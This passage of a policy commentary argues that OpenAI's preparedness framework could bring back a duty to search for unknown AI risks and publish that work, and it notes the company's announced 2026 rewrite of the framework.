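His rating also shows the weakness of scoring unknown dangers, since it is hard to imagine evidence that the right figure was 1.2 instead of 2.2. But OpenAI's 2023 framework never set a scale for unknown risks, as it did for the four named categories. It assigned a team to find them. Outsiders could check that work if the company published how many hours it spent on open-ended testing, which possible hazards it examined and why it dismissed each one. Most of the objections to the old category don't apply to a duty like this, because nobody has to measure a danger before describing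 it.

OpenAI could restore the duty in its new version of the framework. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said at the time.
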